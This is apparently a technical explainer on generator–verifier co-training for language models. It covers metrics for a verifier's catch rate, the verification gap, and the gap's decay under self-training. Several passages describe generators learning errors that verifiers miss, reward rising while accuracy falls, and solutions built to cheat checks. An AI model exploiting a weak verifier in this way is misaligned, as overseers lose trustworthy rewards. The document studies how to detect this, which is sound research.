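# Measuring whether a verifier keeps its advantage over a generator trained alongside it

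## Generators, verifiers and training in rounds

Generator–verifier co-training is a way to make AI models, chiefly large language models, better at solving problems. One model, the generator, writes solutions, and another, the verifier, judges whether each solution is correct. The generator learns to write solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier learns to judge the solutions that the generator now writes. One cycle of this training is called a round. The method works only while the verifier can still catch the generator's mistakes, because an incorrect solution that the verifier accepts earns the same reward as a correct one.

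Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) define the two roles in *Variation in Verification*, and their definitions fit most of this work. A generator takes a problem and returns a response drawn from a probability distribution, so 64 attempts at one problem can yield 64 different solutions. The share of correct responses is the policy accuracy ("policy" is the usual reinforcement learning term for the model being trained). A verifier takes a problem and a response and returns a verdict, 1 for accept or 0 for reject. The verifiers in their study are language models that write out a chain of reasoning before the verdict and are not given the correct answer.

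Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A single multiplication, for example, confirms a factorization that may have been very hard to find. But this advantage isn't guaranteed on every task. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out to train a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. They noted that existing models often declared proofs valid despite obvious logical flaws, so they had to train a verifier before they could train a generator against it.

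### One round, step by step

*RL Tango* (2025) describes Tango, a system with separate generator and verifier models and an answer key for every problem.

1. The generator samples solutions. It receives a batch of problems and writes several solutions to each (five, in Tango).
2. The verifier judges them. It reads each solution without the answer key, comments on every step of the reasoning and ends with an overall verdict.
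3. The generator earns its reward. In the simplest design, a solution earns 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same problem, then adjusts the model so that above-average solutions become more likely and below-average ones less so.
4. A program labels the verdicts. It compares the final answer in a solution with the answer key, which settles whether the verdict on that solution was right. A right verdict earns the verifier 1 and a wrong one 0.
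5. The training algorithm updates the verifier on those rewards, in the same way as it updated the generator.

Tango makes three generator updates for every verifier update, and it draws new solutions for each verifier update. Shao and colleagues train the verifier first in each iteration, then the generator. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains both roles in a single update. When training runs continuously like this, a "round" is the interval between two measurements.

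Designs also differ in how much the verifier's verdicts affect the generator. In Shao and colleagues' design, the verifier's score for a proof (0, 0.5 or 1) is the main part of the generator's reward, so training rewards a flawed proof if the verifier scores it highly. Tango bases most of the generator's reward on the answer key and adds verifier scores for individual steps, which count for less as training proceeds. In CoVerRL, the verdicts determine which problems stay in the training data. A verifier that misses errors harms training in all three designs, most directly in the first. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that the comparison with the group average in step 3 amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong solutions.

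### One model or two

Tango's verifier and generator are different models, and the verifier starts out weaker at mathematics than the generator. CoVerRL uses one model for both roles, and the prompt determines which role it takes. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), each training example for such a model contains a problem, one of the model's own solutions, and a label for whether the solution matches the reference answer. The model earns its reward for judging the solution correctly and gets no credit for solving the problem again. Shao and colleagues' method falls between these two designs. They start each generator from the verifier's weights, and from the second iteration on they start the verifier from a checkpoint that combines both skills.

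Sharing weights between the generator and verifier removes the need for a separate verifier, but it makes the verifier harder to track because training only the generator can make the verifier worse. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied image generators that score their own output. At every checkpoint, they had the verifier score the same set of good and bad outputs. With shared weights, the probability that it ranked a good output above a bad one fell from 0.81 to 0.63, although the training was aimed only at the generator. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a related problem in language models: the generator is rewarded for any change to the shared weights that makes the verifier accept its samples more often, and training the verifier on labeled examples does not fully remove that incentive.

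A frozen verifier, one that training leaves unchanged, is safe from this, but it cannot adapt when the generator starts making new kinds of mistakes.

### Gold labels and pseudo-labels

Step 4 of the loop needs a label for every verdict. A gold label is a judgment of correctness that researchers take as true. It can come from an answer key, a formal proof checker or a human expert. Gold labels can still be wrong, because answer keys and the programs that apply them contain errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that an automatic checker had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct, and the checker had rejected them most often because the answer differed from the key in language, format or notation. An answer key also covers only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as correct.

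Many problems have no answer key, and experts are slow. The alternative is a pseudo-label, which the models produce themselves, most commonly by majority vote. Suppose a generator writes 32 solutions to a problem whose answer is 42. Fourteen end in 41, six end in 42, and the other twelve end in various other wrong numbers. The vote makes 41 the pseudo-label, so training rewards fourteen wrong solutions and penalizes the six right ones. The other twelve still correctly get a low reward, which is why a wrong pseudo-label does less harm early in training than one might expect. Pan and colleagues argue that this protection fades as training continues, because rewarding agreement with the majority makes the answers more alike. More of the solutions then end in 41, and fewer of the rewards are correct.

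The verifier has the same weakness. CoVerRL rewards it for labeling solutions "correct" when they end in the majority answer and "incorrect" when they end in the rarest one. If the majority is wrong, this trains the verifier to approve an error. As a safeguard, the verifier first checks up to eight of the majority solutions, and the system drops the problem unless more than half of them pass. But this safeguard against bad training labels relies on the verifier's own judgment.

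Some systems take their labels from more than one source. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) take the label from the vote when it is lopsided and from the verifier when the votes are scattered. *Soft-SVeRL* trains its verifier on a fixed set of gold-labeled examples plus pseudo-labeled samples from the current generator. Shao and colleagues began with expert scores and, for their last two iterations, replaced the experts with an automatic procedure that collects many analyses of each proof and checks whether the reported flaws are real.

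If a verifier agrees with 95% of its pseudo-labels, that figure measures only how often it agrees with the majority. Measuring how often it is right requires comparing its verdicts with gold labels. These can be a small separate set, which even a system that trains entirely on pseudo-labels can have.

### The four outcomes of a verdict

A solution is correct or wrong, and the verifier accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. The numbers below, invented for illustration, describe 100 solutions from one generator.

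| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by gold label | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong by gold label | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Policy accuracy is 60 out of 100, or 60%. It describes the generator and has nothing to do with the verifier.

The catch rate is the share of wrong solutions that the verifier rejects, which here is 28 out of 40, or 70%. The correct-acceptance rate is the share of correct solutions that it accepts, which is 54 out of 60, or 90%.

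Keeping only the accepted solutions leaves 66, of which 54 are correct, so accuracy rises from 60% to about 82%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives a formula for calculating this figure from the rates alone: policy accuracy times the correct-acceptance rate (0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54), divided by the share of all solutions that the verifier accepts (0.54 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.66). This verifier therefore has a verification advantage over this generator, meaning it separates right solutions from wrong ones well enough that filtering by its verdicts raises accuracy. The size of the rise, 22 points here, is one form of the generation–verification gap.

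Describing a verifier takes both rates, because either one alone is easy to maximize. A verifier that rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. If only 10 of 100 solutions are correct, it also agrees with the answer key on 90 of them, even though it accepts no correct solutions. Early in Tango's training, most solutions were wrong, and without a correction the verifier quickly began answering "incorrect" every time. Tango fixed this by giving more weight to whichever class of solution was rarer.

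The original papers use other names for these quantities, and the names conflict. Zhou and colleagues call the correct-acceptance rate the "true positive rate" and the catch rate the "true negative rate". Gupta and Joshi, like Shao and colleagues, use "false positive" for a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. Pan and colleagues also call the catch rate the "true negative rate", but their "false positive rate" is the share of correct solutions that the verifier rejects, which is the opposite mistake. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by using "true-accept" and "false-accept" rates. The terms "catch rate" and "correct-acceptance rate" also avoid it because they describe what happened to which solutions.

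### Why last round's verifier may fail this round

The table describes one verifier checking the output of one generator. After the next update, the generator will make different mistakes, and the verifier may no longer catch 70% of them.

One reason to expect the verifier's advantage to fall is that better generators make subtler errors. Zhou and colleagues had each of 15 models judge solutions from all 15. A verifier built on Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. At those rates, it would accept about 13 of 40 wrong solutions from the Llama model and about 33 of 40 from Qwen3-32B. Wrong solutions from weak models contain contradictions, whereas those from strong models reason consistently from an early mistake. This is indirect evidence about training, because the study compared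 separate models rather than successive versions of one model.

The other reason is that training selects for solutions the verifier accepts, including wrong ones. Errors that the verifier misses therefore become more common relative to errors that it catches, even if the generator gets no better at mathematics. Published error rates are of little use for measuring this effect. Gupta and Joshi found that almost all of them come from fixed sets of outputs, while the generator's outputs keep changing during training.

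The problem will not show up in the training reward, which can rise even as the policy and the verifier both get worse. Suppose that in the round after the one in the table, only 50 of 100 solutions are correct. The verifier accepts 45 of the correct solutions and 35 of the wrong ones. Policy accuracy has fallen from 60% to 50%, and the catch rate from 70% to 30%. The average reward has still gone up, because the verifier now accepts 80 solutions instead of 66.

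Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no monitoring program can tell from the training record whether some of the accepted solutions are wrong. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct solution, and a record that contains no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. The record is then the same in either case, because correctness doesn't influence anything in it. The assumption about the record doesn't hold for a run like Tango, which has an answer key for every training problem and so already has the gold labels needed to compute a catch rate, but a run on pseudo-labels lacks those gold labels.

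Three comparisons can reveal changes that don't show up in the reward. The simplest compares the verifier's catch rate on fresh and old samples. Fresh samples are solutions from the current generator that the current verifier has not trained on. Old samples come from earlier generators or a fixed benchmark. If the catch rate holds on old samples but drops on fresh ones, the generator now makes errors that the verifier is less able to catch. If it drops on both, the verifier has deteriorated. However, *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that a verifier meant to check one requirement among several can appear to get worse on fresh samples because the generator has mastered that requirement and now fails on the others.

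An audit fills in the table for the current round by comparing the verifier's verdict on each solution with the gold label. It is the most expensive of the three, at least when experts provide the labels, but only an audit identifies which errors the verifier misses.

The last comparison needs only overall rates. The share of solutions that the verifier accepts can serve as an estimate of the policy's accuracy, and gold labels on a sample give the true figure. In the invented example, the verifier accepts 66% of solutions in the first round, when 60% are correct, and 80% in the next, when 50% are correct.

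## Which numbers show a verification advantage

Papers often summarize a verifier's performance during training with one number. *RL Tango* plots an F1 score, Pan and colleagues tabulate the share of verdicts that were right, and Li and colleagues plot an overall error rate. All of these can change while the verifier stays the same, because they also depend on how often the generator is right. Writing every measure in terms of policy accuracy p, the correct-acceptance rate a and the catch rate c shows how large this effect is.

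### What filtering gains

In these symbols, accuracy among the accepted solutions (correct accepted ones divided by all accepted ones) is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation–verification gap as the change in the generator's performance when its outputs are reweighted by the verifier's judgments. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, reweighting means dropping the rejected solutions, so the gap is the fraction above minus p. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* calls the same difference "verifier gain".

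Subtracting p and collecting terms over the common denominator gives

gap = p(1 − p)(a + c − 1) / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

The denominator is the share of solutions that the verifier accepts, so it is positive unless the verifier rejects everything. The factor p(1 − p) is positive when the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Under these conditions, the gap has the same sign as a + c − 1, so it is positive exactly when a + c > 1.

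This means a must be larger than 1 − c, so the verifier has to accept correct solutions more often than wrong ones. It doesn't have to be good at both accepting correct solutions and rejecting wrong ones. A verifier that accepts only 30% of correct solutions but rejects 80% of wrong ones has a sum of 1.1, so filtering by its verdicts helps. One that accepts 90% of solutions whether or not they are correct has a = 0.9 and c = 0.1, which sum to 1, so filtering by its verdicts leaves the expected share of correct solutions unchanged.

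Statisticians call a + c − 1 Youden's J. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the verifier's verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

The same condition applies in training. If a solution earns 1 when the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise, correct solutions earn a on average and wrong ones earn 1 − c. The difference is again J = a + c − 1. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modeled a generator whose training compares each reward with the average for the same problem. In the model, wrong solutions die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative. When J is zero, training favors neither correct nor wrong solutions. They then trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python programs using deliberately corrupted rewards. Its accuracy on separate problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

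Their model also predicts that a noisy verifier with a positive J only slows training down and leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect one. This prediction depends on the verifier's errors being spread evenly over the wrong solutions. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones overall, but 95% of the wrong ones that skip a particular case. Its J is 0.5, but training favors solutions that skip the case because the verifier accepts them more often than correct ones.

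*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the prediction with real test suites that let some wrong programs pass. J was well above zero, and the share of wrong programs that passed shrank in one of the three families studied and stayed flat in the other two. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, and these clustered on a predictable set of tasks, so a positive average J does not rule out frequent errors on particular tasks. Rad and colleagues also note that the two rates may drift as the generator and the source of its rewards change together, so a value of J measured in one round may not hold in the next.

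### Overall accuracy and constant verdicts

The share of verdicts that are right is

pa + (1 − p)c.

Overall accuracy is an average of the catch rate and the correct-acceptance rate, weighted by the shares of wrong and correct solutions the generator produces. When most solutions are wrong, overall accuracy is close to the catch rate. As the generator improves, overall accuracy moves toward the correct-acceptance rate, which is the higher of the two for many verifiers.

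Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions throughout training. Early on, the generator is right 30% of the time and the verifier catches 60% of its errors, so the verifier's overall accuracy is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69. Later, the generator is right 80% of the time and the verifier catches only 30% of its errors, but overall accuracy has risen to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. A chart of overall accuracy would show the verifier improving by nine points, even though the share of errors it catches has halved.

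Any such figure needs to be compared with two baselines that ignore the solutions. Accepting everything gives an accuracy of p, and rejecting everything gives 1 − p. In the example, the real verifier scored lower than rejecting everything would have in the early round (0.70) and lower than accepting everything would have in the later one (0.80).

Filtering with the verifier raised accuracy in both rounds, since a + c was 1.5 in the early round and 1.2 in the later one. The verifier's overall accuracy beats "reject everything" only if more than half of the solutions it accepts are correct, and beats "accept everything" only if more than half of those it rejects are wrong. A verifier can fail either test and still improve on the generator's unfiltered accuracy. Overall accuracy below the baseline is therefore not evidence of an advantage, but it doesn't rule one out.

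Published figures can fall into this range. Pan and colleagues report that CoVerRL training raised the self-verification accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.9% to 58.8% on AIME24, a set of hard competition problems. After training, the model solved 14.6% of those problems at the first attempt. If it was verifying those first attempts, a verifier that rejected everything would have scored about 85%. An accuracy of 58.8% could come from a verifier that accepts every correct solution and rejects 52% of the wrong ones, or from one that accepts no correct solutions and rejects 69% of the wrong ones. On the easier MATH500 problems, the same model's verification accuracy reached 86.5%, while accepting everything would have scored about 77%, so that figure does show some skill.

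Overall accuracy can also rank two verifiers differently depending on the generator. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates for two verifiers. A language model judging MATH-500 solutions accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. These rates don't allow a fair comparison of the two verifiers, because they judged different responses and the reward model's wrong ones were artificially corrupted. But the rates can illustrate how accuracy depends on the generator. With a generator that is right 20% of the time, they would give the reward model an overall accuracy of 91% and the language model 70%. With one that is right 80% of the time, the reward model's accuracy would be 68% and the language model's 80%. Even with that stronger generator, over 99% of the solutions the reward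 model accepted would be correct, compared with 91% for the language model.

An overall error rate has the same weakness because it is one minus the accuracy. Li and colleagues found that when they stopped updating their verifier, its error rate rose above 0.35 as the generator kept improving, and they attribute this to the verifier no longer keeping up. They may well be right, but the error rate combines false acceptances and false rejections. If a frozen verifier is better at catching errors than at recognizing correct work, its error rate would rise simply because there was more correct work to misjudge. For example, a verifier that accepts 60% of correct work (a = 0.6) and catches 90% of errors (c = 0.9) has an error rate of 0.19 when the share of correct work, p, is 0.3, and 0.34 when p is 0.8.

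The type of error matters because a false acceptance rewards a mistake, while a false rejection discards or penalizes good work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) studied models judging their own answers to questions about medical images and found that the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was incorrect than when it was correct. Such a verifier will appear more accurate as its generator improves, because it has fewer incorrect answers to judge.

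### Balanced samples

The usual remedy is to test the verifier on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. A verifier that accepts everything or rejects everything then scores 50%, whatever the generator's accuracy. The share of right verdicts on this test is called balanced accuracy. It equals (a + c)/2, where a and c are the verifier's accuracies on the two kinds of solution, so it exceeds 50% exactly when a + c exceeds 1.

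Zhou and colleagues balanced correct and wrong solutions by drawing eight per problem from a pool of 64, four of each where possible. Very hard problems had fewer than four correct solutions, so they kept those and filled the remaining places with wrong ones. Balancing by selection always runs into this shortage, and it also discards labeled solutions. Computing a from all the correct solutions and c from all the wrong ones, then averaging the two, gives the same measure without needing equal numbers or discarding any solutions.

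*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues for this average as the main way to choose between judges. It covers judges used to compare how often different models do something, such as break a safety rule. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy selected the best judge for ranking the models in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for overall accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

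When a training run uses its verifier to filter solutions, balanced accuracy alone leaves out useful information. A lenient verifier with a = 0.9 and c = 0.6 has the same balanced accuracy, 0.75, as a strict one with a = 0.6 and c = 0.9. If the generator is right 10% of the time, 20% of the solutions the lenient verifier accepts are correct, compared with 40% for the strict one. But the strict verifier also discards four times as many correct solutions, which are scarce at that stage. Which verifier is preferable depends on the run, so it is worth reporting both a and c.

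*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a verifier can reject nearly all invalid solutions and still reject many valid ones. The study asked 19 models to write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task, and scored each model by a + c − 1, scaled so that constant verdicts get 0 and perfect ones 100. The best model, GPT-6-astra, scored 62.1, and its programs rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepted 67.4% of valid ones. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's programs rejected every solution designed to cheat the check but accepted only 23% of valid solutions.

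Balance matters during training as well as in measurement. Pan and colleagues tried combining majority-vote labels with an existing method for training a model to check and revise its own work, without balancing the two kinds of example. The verifier came to reject nearly everything, so its catch rate rose to almost 100% and its correct-acceptance rate fell to almost zero. CoVerRL avoided this by using equal numbers of each kind, along with a different training algorithm.

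### F1 rises with the generator too

F1 is a common choice when one class is rare. It combines precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, with recall, another name for the correct-acceptance rate, by taking their harmonic mean. With "correct" as the positive class it works out to

F1 = 2a / (1 + a + (1 − c)(1 − p)/p).

F1 depends on p only through (1 − p)/p, which falls as the generator improves. So if a and c are constant, F1 rises with the generator's accuracy for any verifier that accepts at least some correct and some wrong solutions. With a = 0.9 and c = 0.6, F1 is 0.64 when the generator is right 30% of the time and 0.90 when it is right 80% of the time. If "wrong" is the positive class, F1 falls as the generator improves, so an unchanged verifier appears to get worse. Collot and colleagues point out that averaging the two versions, known as macro-F1, doesn't remove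 the dependence.

A verifier's F1 can change without any change in the verifier, because the solutions it judges change as the generator trains. *RL Tango* shows this in a test on a simple letter-manipulation task, where one comparison run kept the verifier frozen while the generator trained, and the verifier's F1 still shifted. The shift was slight, and the co-trained verifier's F1 improved steadily, so the effect doesn't account for the improvement on that task. However, Tango's main chart of verifier F1 on mathematics comes from training data and covers a period in which the generator was also improving, so some of the rise would be expected even if the verifier had made no progress.

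The same paper uses a second measure that it also calls F1. On ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions with marked errors, this score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on erroneous solutions and the accuracy on correct ones. The proportion of correct to erroneous solutions doesn't affect it, and a verifier that gives every solution the same verdict scores zero. The two kinds of F1 score are therefore not directly comparable.

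### The gap shrinks when there is little left to fix

The gap measures how much filtering improves accuracy, so it is the natural number for deciding whether another round of training can still help. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, for example, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) expect training on majority votes to give a useful signal as long as the vote produces a positive gap at each iteration. As a measure of the verifier, though, the gap has the opposite fault to accuracy and F1, because it can shrink as the generator improves even if the verifier stays the same. With a = 0.9 and c = 0.6, filtering adds 10 percentage points when the generator is right 80% of the time, under 3 points at 95% and about half a point at 99%. Song and colleagues give the example of a generator that is already right 99% of the time, where even a perfect verifier can add only one point.

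They therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room left for improvement. In the pooled notation this is

relative gap = gap / (1 − p) = p(a + c − 1) / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

A perfect verifier has a relative gap of 1 at any policy accuracy. For an imperfect verifier, the correction goes too far. The factor 1 − p cancels but p remains in the numerator, so the relative gap grows as the generator improves, even if the verifier does not change.

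The table applies all these measures to the example above. The middle column shows what would have happened if the verifier had kept its 60% catch rate.

| | Early: p = 0.3, c = 0.6 | Later, verifier unchanged: p = 0.8, c = 0.6 | Later, verifier worse: p = 0.8, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Best constant verdict | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 ("correct" positive) | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
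| Accuracy among accepted | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Gap | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Relative gap | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Overall accuracy, F1 and accuracy among accepted solutions rise whether or not the verifier got worse, and the gap falls either way. The relative gap moves in different directions in the two cases here only because the verifier's decline is steep. If the catch rate had fallen from 0.60 to 0.39, the relative gap would have stayed at 0.27. Balanced accuracy is the only one of these measures that stays constant when the verifier is unchanged, because it is computed from a and c alone.

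### Averages over problems

For simplicity, all the formulas so far pool the solutions to every problem. Song and colleagues instead define the gap for each prompt and then average across prompts, and the two methods can give very different results.

A verifier can score well on pooled solutions by recognizing which problems are hard, even if it can't tell right solutions from wrong ones on any single problem. For example, an easy problem might have nine correct solutions and one wrong one, and a hard problem one correct solution and nine wrong ones. A verifier that accepts everything on the easy problem and rejects everything on the hard one accepts nine of the ten correct solutions overall and rejects nine of the ten wrong ones. That gives a = c = 0.9, and filtering raises accuracy from 50% to 90%. A training algorithm that compares each reward with the average for the same problem would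 learn nothing from these verdicts, because all solutions to a given problem get the same reward.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined a verifier that scores candidate fixes for real software bugs. The verifier's average score for a task had a correlation of 0.59 with how often the generator solved that task, so the scores partly tracked difficulty. It ranked a good fix above a bad one with probability 0.79 when all tasks were pooled and 0.75 within a task, so pooling made the verifier look only slightly better.

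The programs in Yin and colleagues' benchmark are a more extreme case. In the records of nine models, 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. A correct-acceptance rate of 60% there means that the verifier works on some tasks and is useless on others, rather than that it accepts six in ten correct solutions on every task.

Averaging by problem matters even more for the relative gap, because each problem's gain or loss is divided by that problem's own room for improvement. A small loss on a problem that the generator nearly always solves can outweigh a larger gain on a hard one. For small Sudoku puzzles, Song and colleagues report one model with a gap of +0.04 points but a relative gap of −0.61%. For a much larger model, they report a policy accuracy of 8.82%, a gap of 16.99 points and a relative gap of 20.81%. Dividing the average gap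 by the average room for improvement would have given 18.6%.

Working by problem also requires a rule for problems where the verifier rejects every answer. Zhou and colleagues use the generator's plain accuracy on those problems, so the verifier doesn't lower the score there. Iyengar counts the problem as a failure. The resampling experiments in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* gave the generator up to ten attempts and kept the last one if the verifier rejected them all. A strict verifier will look better under the first rule than under the second, so a reported gap is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

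### Picking one solution out of n

In use, a verifier often has to choose a single answer from several attempts. If the system picks at random among the accepted ones and counts a problem as failed when there are none, Iyengar shows that the chance of ending up with a correct solution is

(pa / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ), where s = pa + (1 − p)(1 − c).

The first factor is the accuracy among accepted solutions, which more attempts cannot raise. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one solution, which approaches 1 as n grows. In the early round of the example, eight attempts contain at least one correct solution 94% of the time, but the system submits a correct one only 49% of the time, and more attempts would not raise that figure.

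The formula holds for one problem or for problems of equal difficulty, but real problems vary widely in difficulty. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets 27% of its attempts at MATH problems right. If the problems were all equally hard, ten attempts would include at least one correct solution on 96% of them. Calculated from the measured success rate on each problem, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The formula therefore has to be applied to each problem separately before the results are averaged.

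As a sign of verification advantage, this measure has the same faults as accuracy among accepted solutions. In the example, it would have risen from 49% to 84% by the later round, even though the verifier had lost half its catch rate. It becomes informative when compared with the accuracy the same n attempts give without the verifier. Picking one attempt at random gives an accuracy of p, and a majority vote is often harder to beat.

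Many systems submit the solution with the highest score instead. The ceiling is then the accuracy at the top of the score range, which may be higher or lower than the average among accepted solutions. With large n, the outcome depends on a few extreme scores, so a verifier that separates most solutions well but gives its highest scores to a few persuasive but wrong solutions will do worse as n increases, even though a and c look fine at any ordinary cutoff.

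### What to report each round

The smallest useful report gives four counts from the table of verdicts, based on gold labels for the current generator's solutions: correct and accepted, correct and rejected, wrong and accepted, and wrong and rejected. These counts determine p, a and c, which in turn determine every pooled measure above, including both constant baselines. No smaller set is enough. For example, overall accuracy and policy accuracy together don't determine a and c, as the AIME24 figures showed.

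Counts are better than percentages because the catch rate is based on fewer wrong solutions as the generator improves. At a policy accuracy of 95%, a sample of 200 solutions contains ten wrong ones. A catch rate of 60% then means the verifier caught six of the ten, and two fewer or two more catches would make it 40% or 80%.

Comparing the gap with a and c also distinguishes two reasons it might fall. If the gap falls while a and c hold steady, the generator is making fewer mistakes. If it falls because c is dropping, the verifier is getting worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

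The report should also include the average per-problem gap and state the rule used for problems where the verifier rejected every solution. The four totals aren't enough to calculate this average, which requires several solutions to each problem. A run that trains by comparing solutions to the same problem already has them.

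## How the gap changes when a model trains on its own judgments

Co-training trains the verifier as well as the generator. The natural comparison is a model that judges its own solutions, trains on the ones it accepts and repeats, with no answer key or outside model adding information. The verifier still changes because it shares its weights with the generator, but the training is not designed to improve its judgment. The gap closes quickly under these conditions, though this alone does not show that the verifier has got worse.

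### The gap closes within a few rounds

Song and colleagues ran the first controlled study of this process, published in December 2024. They used four sizes of Qwen-1.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and chose base models because instruction tuning could have confounded the results. In each round, the model wrote 128 solutions to every problem and reviewed each one once, giving a short justification and a verdict. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the solutions it had accepted, and used the updated model to write and review solutions in the next round.

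On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, filtering initially raised accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the 7B model, 1.8 for the 14B, 3.1 for the 32B and 3.6 for the 72B. The gap fell close to zero within two or three rounds at every size. On the harder MATH problems, the gap took four rounds to fall that far. Larger models did not keep their gap longer.

The method of verification made more difference than model size. Song and colleagues also tried a multiple-choice version, in which the model writes no reasoning and scores a solution by the probability it assigns to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". For the 7B model, this gave a larger initial gap, 7.2 points, but the gap fell to almost nothing after one round. Written reviews had improved accuracy slightly on most questions, whereas multiple choice quickly made accuracy on individual questions either very high or very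 low. A large gap in the first round therefore doesn't reliably predict how many useful rounds will follow.

### Accuracy can rise for other reasons

After the first update, the 7B and 14B models were both more accurate than the accepted solutions. If training had only taught the generator to imitate those solutions, its accuracy could not have exceeded theirs. For the 7B model, that limit was about 57%, the original 53.2% plus the gap of 4.1 points.

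Song and colleagues attributed the surplus to formatting. Their strict grader accepts only answers in a required format, while a more flexible one also accepts other formats. The two graders' results differed before training and matched after the first round, so the model had learned to format its answers properly without getting more of them right. They say that practice on simple problems could also improve reasoning on harder ones, but they observed only the formatting effect.

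A rise in accuracy from one round to the next therefore does not measure what the verifier contributed. The gap has to be calculated from solutions generated before the update, and scoring those solutions with both graders shows how much of any later gain comes from formatting.

### Two equations for the decay

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried to describe the whole training trajectory mathematically in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. Their "solver" is the model writing a single response. Their "verifier" is the same model choosing from 16 responses. It scores them all, discards those below a threshold and picks the remaining one with the highest length-adjusted probability. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the chosen responses.

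They measure both capabilities by uncertainty, the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to a response. Lower uncertainty counts as higher capability. Writing U_s for the solver's uncertainty and U_v for the verifier's, the gap is G = U_s − U_v, and the two equations are

dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE.

Here t is training time in epochs (passes through the training data), and E is a driving force that grows with the gap and is zero when the gap is zero. The constants α and β set how fast the solver and the verifier improve. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

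dG/dt = −(α − β)E.

Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, meaning that the solver improves faster than the verifier, and this assumption makes the gap close. The same equations would make the gap widen if β were larger, so they describe how the gap closes but don't explain why.

To solve the equation, they replace E with a straight line, kG − b. With G₀ as the gap at the start, the result is exponential decay:

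G(t) ≈ (G₀ − b/k)e^(−k(α−β)t) + b/k.

The part of the gap above b/k shrinks by the same proportion in each unit of time, so the gap levels off at b/k, which need not be zero. But this plateau comes from the straight line. Under the original assumption, E is zero only when the gap is zero, so the gap would keep shrinking to zero.

The equations also give the solver's total improvement, which is α/(α − β) times the reduction in the gap. If the verifier does not improve (β = 0), the solver's improvement equals that reduction. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, the solver's improvement is twice the reduction, and at nine tenths of the solver's rate it is ten times the reduction. Within this framework, this larger improvement is the argument for training the verifier too.

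### What the fit leaves open

Sun and colleagues trained small Phi and Llama models for ten epochs and fitted exponential curves to the measured uncertainties. The curves for Phi-4-mini had an R² above 0.9 on both GSM8K and MATH (1 would be a perfect fit), and those for the other models also fitted well. A plot of the gap against its rate of change was close to a straight line, which supports the linear approximation.

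This is good evidence about how uncertainty falls, but weaker evidence about verification. Training minimizes the verifier's uncertainty, so its decline shows that the optimization worked. The verifier's uncertainty also starts below the solver's almost by construction, because the selection rule favors probable responses. None of these quantities uses gold labels.

Sun and colleagues checked uncertainty against accuracy separately. For most combinations of model and dataset, the two moved in opposite directions, as the theory requires, with correlations of −0.96 or stronger on GSM8K. But for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, the correlation was slightly positive, at about 0.17. After several epochs, both Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-3-mini became less accurate on MATH while their uncertainty kept falling. Sun and colleagues suggest that some of the selected responses were wrong answers to which the model gave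 a high probability, so training made it more confident in its mistakes.

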